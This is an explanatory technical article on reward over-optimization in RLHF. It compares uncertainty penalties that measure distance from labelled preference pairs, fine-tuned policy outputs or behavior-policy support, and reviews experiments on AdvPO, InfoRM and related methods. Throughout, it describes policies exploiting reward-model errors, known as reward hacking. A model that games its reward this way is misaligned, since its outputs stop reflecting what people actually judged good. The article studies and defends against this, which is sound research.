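# Choosing the reference set for judging reward model reliability: preference data, reference-policy samples or behavior-policy support

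## Why a reward model needs a reference set

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's judgements of its output. People compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to reproduce those choices as a numerical score, and further training then makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring responses. The score is used in place of human judgement for responses that nobody has read. It is reliable for some responses but not others, and the usual kind of reward model returns only a single number, with no indication of how much evidence supports it.

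Many methods therefore compare each new response with a reference set, which is a body of responses, or a probability distribution over responses, for which there is some reason to trust the score. The further a response lies from the set, the more the method lowers its reward. There are several candidates for this set, and the choice between them is less obvious than it looks. They are nearly the same under some conditions, which makes them easy to confuse when they differ.

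### The training pipeline

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the classic recipe in three steps. In the first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers take a pretrained language model, which only continues text, and train it on example prompts and answers to predict each answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The result is called the SFT policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Here the policy $\pi(y \mid x)$ gives the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for this recipe, used on the order of 10,000 examples for SFT, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

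The reward model usually starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, $r(x,y)$. Its training data are the labelled pairs: a prompt, the response that a labeller chose ($y_c$) and the one that the labeller rejected ($y_r$). The Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, connects scores to choices:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

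Training minimizes the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over the dataset:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

If the chosen response scores two points higher than the rejected one, the model gives the labeller's choice a probability of 88 percent and the loss is 0.13. If the rejected response scores two points higher instead, the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same amount to both has no effect, even if that amount varies from pair to pair.

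In the third step the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \eta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

averaged over prompts. The subtracted term is the KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over responses drawn from the current policy; $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, usually the SFT policy; and $\eta$ sets the price of moving away from it. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still use a penalty of this form in 2026.

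*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) starts from the known optimum of the KL-regularized objective, $\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\eta}$. With $\eta = 0.1$, a response that the reward model overrates by one point receives $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times the weight that a correct score would have given it. Errors do not average out, because the optimization selects for them. The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference policy, but it does not guarantee that the reward is accurate nearby.

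### Over-optimization and the gold-model experiment

Continued training can raise the learned score while the quality it was supposed to track stalls or falls, a problem called over-optimization. Measuring it requires knowing the true quality at many points in a training run, and collecting that many human labels is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its score, the gold reward, as the true quality. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one with the higher gold reward. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of those pairs, then optimized policies against the proxies and measured how the gold reward changed.

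Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward rose and then fell as $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, increased. For best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, the gold reward followed $d(a - b\,d)$, where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. This curve peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ and returns to its starting value at $d = a/b$. For reinforcement learning, the fit was $d(a - b\log d)$. More labelled data gave higher gold scores and less over-optimization, although below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance.

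Noise in the proxy reward can explain why the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy, but it may not explain why the gold reward falls. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise. Selecting for a high proxy then partly selects for noise, so the expected gold gain is only a fraction of the proxy gain, or one half if gold reward and noise vary equally. But Gao and colleagues show that the gold reward keeps increasing with the proxy when the gold reward is normally distributed and the noise is either normal or bounded. The gold reward does eventually fall in their experiments, so either the noise there is neither normal nor bounded, or there is another cause. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, name extrapolation error as a primary cause. The policy drifts towards responses unlike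 anything in the reward model's training data, where the score may be far too high. A penalty on distance from a reference set is meant to limit extrapolation, but it does not reduce the noise in the scores of familiar responses, whichever reference set is used.

Later experiments kept the design but changed the model sizes. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, used a 7-billion-parameter gold model with proxies of 70 and 160 million. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a gold model of 70 billion and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion to study how far a policy should move for a given amount of data. They conclude that the attainable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence developers allow. Increasing the comparisons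 from a thousand to a million doubles $\log M$, which justifies about twice the divergence and yields about 1.4 times the gain.

An obvious weakness of the design is that the gold model is itself a network. A proxy that makes the same errors will look accurate, and the evaluation may miss failures that any human reader would notice. A less obvious weakness concerns where the labelled pairs come from.

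### Four distributions

At least four distributions over responses are in play during RLHF.

| Distribution | What it consists of | Does it change during reinforcement learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled responses | The chosen and rejected responses in the preference dataset | Only if developers collect more pairs |
| SFT policy's outputs | Whatever the fine-tuned model generates, in unlimited supply | No |
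| Behavior policy (β) | The next-token probabilities of a language model fitted to the labelled responses | Only if developers refit it |
| Current policy's outputs | Whatever the model generates at the present step of training | Yes, with every update |

Dai and colleagues define the behavior policy, β, as the next-token distribution of the reward model's training data. They borrow the term from offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed record of past actions. β can assign a probability to a response that isn't in the dataset. It also reflects the rejected responses as much as the chosen ones, so a high probability under β doesn't mean the response is good. Some authors use "behavior policy" for the model that originally generated the responses, which differs from β whenever the fit is imperfect or several models generated the responses.

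In the simplest case, as in Wolf and colleagues' first round, the SFT policy writes both responses in every pair. The labelled responses are then a sample from the SFT policy, and β is fitted to that sample, so it estimates the same policy. Up to sampling and fitting error, the first three rows of the table describe one distribution, and the choice of reference among them matters little. But the sample is finite, so the SFT policy can still generate responses that no labeller has compared.

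Gao and colleagues also drew their pairs from the policy, and Aouad and colleagues drew theirs from a fixed reference policy, sampling 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. So the standard gold-model experiment is run in the situation where the choice of reference set makes the least difference.

Outside that experiment, the distributions can easily differ. Aouad and colleagues took their prompts from Arena, a public site where, as Lambert describes it, users compare the responses of anonymous models head to head. Had they also trained on the site's votes, the labelled responses would have come from many models, so β would have been a mixture of those models, while the SFT policy's outputs would have been the same as before. Using old data can also make the distributions differ. Lambert gives six weeks as a typical delivery period for a contract with a labelling vendor, and a team that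 updates its model in the meantime ends up with labels on several versions of it. In repeated RLHF, if a team collects the same number of pairs in each of four rounds and keeps them all, only a quarter come from the original SFT policy.

The current policy starts out identical to the SFT policy and diverges from it during training. Wolf and colleagues describe how, as the two diverge, the reward model has to score responses that differ from its training data. If the preference pairs came from other models, however, the policy may not start close to that data, and some movement away from the SFT policy may bring it closer to the kinds of responses that are well labelled.

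### Distance, support and coverage

In the theoretical model of Aouad and colleagues, each response has its own independent reward. A label on one response therefore carries no information about any other, and the trustworthy set contains only the responses that appear in some comparison. Real reward models are useful because they generalize beyond those responses, so judging them requires a way to express how far they generalize, and researchers have proposed several.

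The first ingredient is the embedding of a response, a vector $h(x,y)$ that represents it inside the network. In a standard reward model, this is the final hidden state at the last token, and the score is a linear function of it, $r = w^\top h + b$. A three-hundred-word response might become a list of 4,096 numbers, so the distance between two responses can be measured as the distance between their lists.

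Ordinary distance treats all directions in that space alike. Mahalanobis distance rescales each direction by how much the reference set varies along it:

$$D(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean embedding of the set and $\Sigma$ its covariance matrix. If the set has a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along another, with no correlation between them, a response 10 units from the mean lies at distance 1 in the first direction and distance 10 in the second.

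The support of a distribution is the set of all outcomes to which it gives more than zero probability. If β puts 0.98 on "Paris" and 0.02 on "the" after the words "The capital of France is", both tokens are in its support, even though one is far more likely. Dai and colleagues count a response as supported only if every token in it is supported. A neural language model gives every token some probability, so practical versions need a small threshold instead of zero.

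Coverage is a matter of degree and depends on the largest value of the ratio $\pi(y \mid x)/p_D(y \mid x)$, where $\pi$ is the current policy and $p_D$ is the distribution that the labelled responses came from. If the current policy gives a certain answer 20 percent of the time and the data source gave it 0.1 percent of the time, the ratio is 200. That answer is inside the data source's support, but its expected count in 600 responses sampled from that source is only 0.6. Aouad and colleagues cite an earlier theoretical result that a policy trained on the plain maximum-likelihood reward can fail, while one trained on a deliberately pessimistic reward succeeds, provided that a coverage condition holds.

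All of these formulas accept any reference set, and the meaning of the resulting number depends on which set is used. It can measure how much information the labels carry about a response, or how typical the response is of some model. Suppose the SFT policy writes poems and legal advice in equal parts, but labellers have compared only poems. A piece of legal advice is then typical of the policy, but the reward model can score it only by extrapolating from poems. Conversely, blunt one-line refusals might be rare from the SFT policy but common in a preference dataset that other models wrote, so the reward model would score them reliably.

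Measuring from the labelled responses still leaves part of the problem. If a dataset contains many long and many short responses, but the two responses in each pair have the same length, a new response of either length falls well within the set's range. The labels still don't determine how length affects the score, because no pair differs in length. A Bradley-Terry label constrains only $w^\top(h_c - h_r)$, which depends on the difference between the two embeddings. A dataset can therefore contain many responses of some kind without a single pair whose difference is informative about that kind.

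Existing methods use different reference sets. AdvPO, introduced in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024), estimates the reward model's uncertainty from its embeddings. InfoRM, a reward model with a compressed internal representation, is accompanied by a penalty that measures distance from the SFT policy's outputs. BSPO, from Dai and colleagues, penalizes tokens outside the support of the behavior policy β.

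Hahami and colleagues provide a standard for judging such penalties. They replace the single score with a probability distribution over possible rewards. If that distribution is normal with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, a worst-case argument gives an effective reward of $m - s^2/2\eta$, provided that the same coefficient $\eta$ governs both the KL penalty and the degree of caution. The amount subtracted depends on how uncertain the reward is, not on how typical the response is. One can try to estimate $s^2$ directly by training several reward models and measuring their disagreement, but Dai and colleagues point out that all of them may make the same mistake on unfamiliar responses. A squared distance from a reference set takes less computation, and is a sound substitute to the extent that it rises and falls with $s^2$. Distance from typical outputs may well do so if labellers mostly saw typical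 outputs, which depends on who wrote the responses they compared.

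## Distance to the human-labelled pairs

Human judgement enters a reward model only through the labelled pairs, so they are the most direct candidate for a reference set. The argument for using them relies on the score being linear, $r = w^\top h$ plus an irrelevant constant. Most of the information in the embedding $h$ comes from pretraining on a very large body of text, but the weights $w$ come from the preference data alone. The labels can determine the weight for a direction if the labelled responses vary widely along it, but if they hardly vary, the weight is little better than a guess. An error in that weight then produces a large error in the score of any response far out in that direction.

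*Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) bases AdvPO on this argument. It cites experiments in which researchers froze a trained network, refitted only its last layer on a small dataset free of a misleading correlation, and found that the network relied on the correlation much less. The embedding already held the right information, so the problem was in the old last-layer weights.

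### From error in the weights to error in the reward

AdvPO summarizes the labelled responses in a matrix:

$$M = \lambda I + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( h_{c,i}\,h_{c,i}^\top + h_{r,i}\,h_{r,i}^\top \right)$$

The sum runs over the $N$ labelled pairs and includes both the chosen response ($c$) and the rejected one ($r$). The small constant $\lambda$ makes the matrix invertible. For any unit vector $v$, $v^\top M v$ is $\lambda$ plus the sum of the squared positions of all labelled responses along $v$. It is large in directions where there are many labelled responses or where they extend far from the origin.

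Let $\hat w$ be the estimated weights and $w^*$ the weights that would reproduce the true reward. The proof first bounds the error in the weights. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\lVert \hat w - w^* \rVert_M = \sqrt{(\hat w - w^*)^\top M\,(\hat w - w^*)} \le b$$

where $b$ depends on the dataset and grows as $\delta$ shrinks. The true weights then lie in an ellipsoid around the estimate, which is narrow in directions where $M$ is large. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality converts this into a bound on the reward of any one response:

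$$|h^\top \hat w - h^\top w^*| \;\le\; \lVert \hat w - w^* \rVert_M \,\sqrt{h^\top M^{-1} h} \;\le\; b\,\sqrt{h^\top M^{-1} h} \;=\; U(x,y)$$

$U$ is AdvPO's uncertainty score. Developers can invert $M$ once, before reinforcement learning begins. Scoring a response then takes one matrix-vector product, which is about 17 million multiplications for an embedding of 4,096 numbers. Running the network takes far more computation.

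The theorem assumes an infinitely wide network with a positive definite neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one example changes the network's output on another. At infinite width, training behaves like fitting a linear model with fixed features. The true reward then equals $h^\top w^*$ plus a remainder, which reflects the gap between the learned embedding and an ideal one. The theorem bounds this remainder by a constant. Zhang and colleagues drop the constant when they compare responses because it is the same for all of them, but the remainder itself can differ between responses. $U$ therefore ranks responses correctly only if the embedding is already adequate and most of the error lies in the weights.

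### Why the score counts labels

$U$ looks like a Mahalanobis distance, but it behaves differently as the dataset grows. Suppose there are $n$ labelled responses, two per pair, with average second moment $S = \frac{1}{n}\sum h h^\top$. If $\lambda$ is negligible, $M = nS$ and

$$\sqrt{h^\top M^{-1} h} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\,\sqrt{h^\top S^{-1} h}$$

When the embeddings have a mean of zero, the second factor is the Mahalanobis distance from the labelled responses. Ignoring $b$, a response 4 units from the mean in a direction where the second moment is 1 scores 0.4 with 100 labelled responses and 0.04 with 10,000. Its Mahalanobis distance is 4 in both cases, because a larger sample from the same distribution gives a better estimate of the covariance without changing it. The Mahalanobis penalty that uses the SFT policy's outputs also stays the same however many outputs developers generate.

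The difference matters most for unusual responses that labellers have still judged many times. Suppose 100 of 10,000 labelled responses are one-line refusals, which are at 10 on an axis where all the others are at zero. The squared positions on that axis sum to 10,000, so a new refusal scores $10/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.1$. Its Mahalanobis distance from the whole set is about 10, which would mark it as an extreme outlier even though labellers have judged a hundred responses like it.

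### What a comparison adds

A labeller's choice constrains only the difference between two rewards, yet $M$ adds up the embeddings one at a time. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework from ETH Zurich for comparing methods that attach uncertainty to reward models, includes a method that handles this differently. Its "Bayesian linear head" begins with a normal distribution over the weights and updates it on the comparisons. The resulting uncertainty has the same form, $\sqrt{h^\top H^{-1} h}$, with another matrix:

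$$H = \lambda I + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma'(r_{c,i} - r_{r,i})\,(h_{c,i} - h_{r,i})(h_{c,i} - h_{r,i})^\top$$

$H$ is the curvature of the training loss, including the term that keeps the weights small, and describes how quickly the loss rises as the weights move away from their best values. The factor $\sigma'$, the slope of the logistic function, is 0.25 when the two scores are equal and about 0.02 when they differ by four points, so a pair whose outcome the model already predicts confidently adds little to $H$. The experiments in *RewardUQ* leave this factor out to save computation. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies the same kind of last-layer calculation to a trained reward model and uses the uncertainty to choose which pairs people should label.

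The two matrices can give very different uncertainties when the responses in each pair have the same length. For example, suppose there are 5,000 such pairs, half with two long responses and half with two short ones, and one coordinate of the embedding is +1 for long and −1 for short. With $\lambda = 1$, $M$ is 10,001 along this coordinate, so length contributes only 0.01 to the uncertainty of a new response. $H$ is 1 because every difference in length is zero, so the contribution is 1, which is correct. For data like these, $b$ would have to be far larger for the ellipsoid in AdvPO's proof to reliably contain the true weights.

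Along any direction, the comparisons' contribution to $H$ is at most half the labelled responses' contribution to $M$. A direction that is poorly covered in $M$ is therefore also poorly covered by the comparisons, but one that is well covered in $M$ may not be. This makes AdvPO's score better evidence that a reward is unreliable than that it is reliable.

### Pessimism over the reward weights

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) gives a small example of why uncertainty should affect the choice of response. Two responses have almost the same estimated reward, but the slightly higher estimate is much more uncertain. Ordinary RLHF picks the response with the higher estimate, while a pessimistic method, which scores each response by a low but plausible value of its reward, picks the other.

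AdvPO applies pessimism to the weights. It looks for the policy that does best under the least favourable weights in the ellipsoid:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\lVert w - \hat w\rVert_M \le b}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[w^\top h(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[w^\top h(x,y_{\text{base}})\big] - \eta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $y_{\text{base}}$ is a baseline answer to the same prompt, which Zhang and colleagues call a reference response. It can be an answer that annotators marked as good or an output of the SFT policy. Let $g$ be the policy's average embedding minus the baseline's average embedding. The part of the objective that depends on the weights is then simply $w^\top g$, and the minimum of a linear function over an ellipsoid has a closed form:

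$$w_{\text{low}} = \hat w - \frac{b}{\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1} g}}\, M^{-1} g, \qquad w_{\text{low}}^\top g = \hat w^\top g - b\,\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1} g}$$

Suppose the embedding has two coordinates, the estimated weight on each is 1, and the policy has moved one unit from the baseline along both. Let $M$ be 10,000 along the coordinate with many labels and 100 along the one with few, with $b = 3$. The least favourable weights are then about 0.997 and 0.70. They reduce the estimated gain over the baseline from 2 to 1.70, almost entirely through the coordinate with few labels.

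The baseline is there because comparisons identify only differences in reward. Embeddings usually share a large common component, which would be part of $g$ without a baseline. The minimization would then use much of its allowance to lower the weights along this component, which reduces the reward of every response by about the same amount and gives no information about which response is better. Subtracting the baseline removes the common component. Zhang and colleagues add that the baseline term pulls the policy towards the baseline answers, and that this helps if those answers have a positive true reward on average. Comparisons don't determine where zero lies on the reward scale, so in practice the condition means the baseline answers should be good.

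AdvPO uses the labelled pairs to set the penalty for moving in each direction, and the baseline answers to set the point from which it measures movement. If the baseline consists of SFT outputs, the penalty is zero at the start of training, even where the labels cover those outputs poorly. For example, if a policy writes both poems and legal advice but only the poems are labelled, its legal advice carries no penalty until training changes it. The penalty is then larger for changes in directions along which the labelled poems hardly vary.

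The penalty applies to the policy's average embedding, so it is milder than a separate penalty on each response. Suppose half of the policy's responses lie 4 units to one side of the baseline and half lie 4 units to the other, in a direction where $M$ is 100. Individual penalties would average $0.4b$. AdvPO's penalty is zero, because a wrong weight in that direction would overrate one half by as much as it underrated the other. Once the policy favours the side with the higher estimated reward, $g$ is no longer zero and the penalty becomes positive.

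Hahami and colleagues' formula deducts each response's variance divided by $2\eta$. AdvPO's deduction is instead proportional to a standard deviation, and $b$ sets its size independently of the KL penalty. In practice the theorem doesn't supply $b$, so Zhang and colleagues tried $b^2$ = 1, 5, 10 and 15, looking for the value that kept uncertainty stable late in training and gave the highest reward on validation prompts. The theorem's guarantee therefore doesn't cover the tuned penalty, although the penalty's form comes from the theorem.

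### The 2024 experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested the score and the training method separately. They used the datasets Anthropic HH, which contains dialogues with an assistant meant to be helpful and harmless, and TL;DR, which contains summaries of Reddit posts.

To test the score, they had a 13-billion-parameter gold model relabel the responses in each dataset, flipped 30 percent of the labels at random, and trained a 7-billion-parameter proxy on the result. They then optimized a policy against the proxy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), setting the KL coefficient to zero to provoke severe over-optimization. The labelled responses came from the existing datasets, whereas in many gold-model experiments they are sampled from the SFT policy.

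Zhang and colleagues found a positive Pearson correlation between $U$ and the gap between the gold and proxy rewards on both datasets. Disagreement among three 7-billion-parameter reward models tracked the gap about as well but took much more computation. Disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter models, which together are closer in size to AdvPO's single reward model, correlated more weakly with the gap, and on TL;DR the correlation was negative.

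A positive correlation is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the samples came from throughout a training run, and over-optimization increases both the reward gap and the distance from the starting policy. Any measure of drift would correlate with the gap to some extent. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, the preprint of the same work, partly answers this objection by comparing $U$ with the uncertainty from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that is more certain near the examples it has seen, using 2,000 training points. On TL;DR, the Gaussian process uncertainty rose sharply between steps 100 and 500, while the gold and proxy rewards still agreed, but $U$ did not. So $U$ was measuring something more specific than drift, at least in that run. The experiment didn't compare $U$ with distance from the SFT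 policy's outputs, which would have been more useful for choosing a reference set.

The test of the training method used real human preferences and a KL coefficient of 0.05. It compared responses from two policies on 200 HH prompts and 100 TL;DR prompts. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, with the order swapped, and three people decided the cases where its verdicts conflicted or it declared a tie.

| AdvPO against | HH: win / tie / lose (%) | TL;DR: win / tie / lose (%) |
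|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31 / 49 / 20 | 75 / 7 / 18 |
| PPO with baseline answers | 35.5 / 39.5 / 25 | 55 / 6 / 39 |
| AdvPO without baseline answers | 36.5 / 33 / 30.5 | 74 / 9 / 17 |
| PPO with a separate penalty $U$ on each response | 36 / 39.5 / 24.5 | 67 / 3 / 30 |

On HH, AdvPO won 62 comparisons against PPO and lost 40. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in 25. Against the version without baseline answers, AdvPO won 73 and lost 61, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in three. So the HH data give modest support for AdvPO and hardly any for using baseline answers. Zhang and colleagues attribute the smaller effect on HH to the uneven quality of its baseline answers.

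The TL;DR margins are much larger, but pessimism doesn't account for their full size. AdvPO's lead over PPO is 57 percentage points, and it falls to 16 when PPO also subtracts the reward of the baseline answers. With a fixed reward model, subtracting a baseline leaves the best policy unchanged, so PPO must have gained from it in some other way, perhaps through less noisy updates. With 100 prompts, a 16-point lead could arise by chance about one time in eight. For PPO, the researchers chose the checkpoint with the highest validation reward, but for AdvPO they also required that uncertainty not keep rising, so some of the benefit may come from a better choice of when to stop.

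### Later tests

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) tested AdvPO with newer models and a different training algorithm. The researchers sampled the preference pairs from the SFT policy and measured how often a gold model preferred the trained policy's response to one written by a person. "Plain RL" below is Dr.GRPO, an algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. SignCert-PO is the researchers' own method.

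| Task and policy | SFT policy | Plain RL | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 58.1 | 66.0 |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 69.1 (one run) | 72.0 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 90.0 (one run) | 91.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

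AdvPO's win rate was more than double plain RL's for the smallest policy, but about nine points lower for Qwen2.5 1.5B. For the two larger TL;DR policies, its advantage is within the variation between runs of plain RL. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, plain RL made the policy worse than it was before training, and AdvPO roughly restored the starting level. These results fit a method that mainly helps where plain RL would damage the policy. AdvPO also made each training step about 45 to 53 percent slower than plain RL in the two configurations that Ono and colleagues timed, a substantial slowdown for a method described as lightweight.

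SignCert-PO did better than AdvPO in all six settings, even though it does not use the labelled pairs. It divides the difference between a response's reward and the group's average reward by the distance between the response's embedding and the group's average embedding. The result is the size of the smallest change in $w$ that would move the response to the other side of the average. Where this change is small, the method shrinks or even reverses the update. Ono and colleagues designed SignCert-PO and ran AdvPO only once in two settings, but they tuned every method by the same gold win rate. Their results suggest that much of the protection may come from limiting updates where rankings are fragile, which does not require knowing where the labelled pairs lie.

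Ono and colleagues also raise two objections to AdvPO. The first is that it needs the reward model's training data, which is often unavailable when the reward model comes from another organization. However, AdvPO can work without the pairs themselves if the publisher releases $M$, a table of about 17 million numbers for a 4,096-dimensional embedding, and the text can stay private. The second objection is that AdvPO applies one set of pessimistic weights to all responses, so a response with a reliable ranking gets the same penalty as one with a fragile ranking. This is overstated, because AdvPO's correction to a response is proportional to $h^\top M^{-1} g$ and varies with its embedding. But the correction depends on how far the response lies along the policy's average movement, so two responses at the same position along it receive the same correction even if only one has a reliable ranking.

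### Rejected responses, noisy labels and merged embeddings

Half of the responses in the labelled pairs were rejected. $M$ treats these as covered too, so a new response that resembles one gets a low uncertainty score even if it is bad. This is usually correct, because $U$ measures how well the labels support the reward model's score, and that score already accounts for quality. If people have repeatedly rejected rude answers, the reward model has good evidence that rudeness deserves a low score. The policy then gains nothing by producing rude answers, and an additional penalty for unfamiliarity would be redundant.

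The worry is more serious when labellers compared bad responses only with each other. Suppose that for some kind of post, both summaries in every pair contain invented details. The labels then show which inventions people dislike less, but not how far such summaries fall below an accurate one. The reward model has to infer that gap from other posts. Each of these pairs still increases $M$, even though its label doesn't show the gap. $H$ does better because it grows only along directions in which the two summaries differ.

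Noisy labels are a more serious problem, because neither matrix uses the labellers' verdicts directly. If someone swapped the chosen and rejected responses in every pair, the reward model would learn the opposite preferences but $M$ would be the same. Random noise spread evenly over the data does limited harm. When 30 percent of labels are flipped, a label on two closely matched responses carries $(1 - 0.6)^2 = 0.16$ times as much information as a clean one, so 10,000 noisy comparisons carry about as much information as 1,600 clean ones and the uncertainty should be 2.5 times larger everywhere. A larger $b$ can correct for this. The gold-model test of AdvPO used evenly spread noise, so it doesn't show how the score performs when the noise is concentrated in one area, such as legal questions judged by non-lawyers. In that area $U$ would be too low relative to other areas. If labellers share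 a bias, more labels make the problem worse, because the ellipsoid shrinks around the wrong weights.

Several recent reward models try to represent noise explicitly. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each response its own standard deviation as well as an average reward. If two responses differ by one point and their noise is independent, the better one wins about 92 percent of comparisons when both standard deviations are 0.5, and about 64 percent when both are 2. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) captures ambiguity in people's preferences by treating the representation of a response as random, and the model's lack of knowledge by treating the final-layer weights as random. These estimates could be used to give noisy pairs less weight in $M$ or $H$. However, the usual training format discards some of the necessary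 information. Hahami and colleagues point out that it records a 51 percent preference and a 99 percent preference as the same verdict, and they recommend keeping the annotators' confidence.

The remaining difficulty is that the network can give an accurate summary and an inaccurate one the same embedding. Suppose one summary says that the writer of a post left a job and another says that the writer lost it. If their embeddings are the same, they receive the same reward and the same $U$ under any weights. If labellers have seen many accurate summaries with that embedding, $U$ will be low for the inaccurate one too. This error belongs to the remainder that AdvPO drops from its bound, so no choice of $b$ makes the score sensitive to it.

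The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. In *RewardUQ*, uncertainty methods that relied on a fixed embedding did much better when they started from a model trained on about 26 million preference pairs. When they started from a general-purpose language model, methods that adjusted the network's inner layers did better. The tests used held-out comparisons and no reinforcement learning. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) describes earlier work in which ensembles that varied only the last layer brought limited improvement, while ensembles with small trainable additions inside the network did about as well as full ones. By contrast, Ono and colleagues found that a ranking's fragility under changes to the last layer alone predicted its fragility under changes to the whole network well, with a rank correlation of 0.72.

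That result concerns responses whose ranking would change if the weights changed slightly. It doesn't help with a flawed response that has the same embedding as good ones, because its ranking is as stable as theirs. Reinforcement learning can make such flawed responses more common than they were in the SFT policy's outputs, because they get a high reward and $U$ penalizes them no more than it penalizes the good ones.

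## Distance to the outputs of the fine-tuned policy

Labelled pairs are expensive and sometimes unavailable, but developers can easily generate as many outputs from the SFT policy as they like before reinforcement learning starts. They can also use the same prompts as training, whereas the labelled pairs may come from quite different ones. Because training starts from the SFT policy, distance from these outputs also shows how far training has changed the policy. But generating the outputs involves no human judgement, so anyone who uses them as a reference set needs some further reason to think that the reward is accurate near them.

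Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) give two such reasons in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. They observe that bad responses tend to lie far from the SFT outputs, and they prove that penalizing this distance amounts to pessimism about the reward.

### A reward model with a bottleneck

The method depends on an unusual reward model, InfoRM, which Miao, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *InfoRM* (2024). InfoRM compresses the usual embedding, which records many things that labellers don't care about, into a much shorter latent vector $z$, typically of 128 numbers. For each coordinate $j$, the network outputs a mean $m_j$ and a standard deviation $s_j$, and draws $z_j$ from the normal distribution with those parameters. A small second network computes the reward from $z$ alone. The training loss adds a price for information, with a coefficient $\kappa$:

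$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(r_c - r_r) + \kappa \sum_{y \in \{y_c,\,y_r\}} \sum_j \tfrac{1}{2}\left(m_j^2 + s_j^2 - 1 - \ln s_j^2\right)$$

The added term is the KL divergence of each coordinate's distribution from a standard normal. A coordinate with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every response adds no penalty, but it is only noise and cannot help to predict a preference. One with mean 2 and standard deviation 1 adds a penalty of 2, or 0.2 when weighted by $\kappa = 0.1$, the value that worked best. Training therefore keeps a feature only if it improves the prediction of labellers' choices by more than the weighted penalty it adds.

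The bottleneck appears to improve the reward model itself, before any reference set is used. With Llama2-7B as the underlying model, Miao and colleagues found that InfoRM predicted held-out choices from its training datasets about as well as a standard reward model did. On RewardBench, a collection of comparisons from other sources, InfoRM was 68.7 percent accurate and the standard model 64.9 percent. The advantage was smaller with Qwen2.5-7B, at 78.5 percent against 77.3.

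### The penalty and the outlier count

The penalty is called IBL, for information bottleneck latent regularization. Before reinforcement learning, developers run SFT responses through InfoRM and compute the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of their latent vectors. The policy then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\,r(x,y) - \gamma\sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}\,\right]$$

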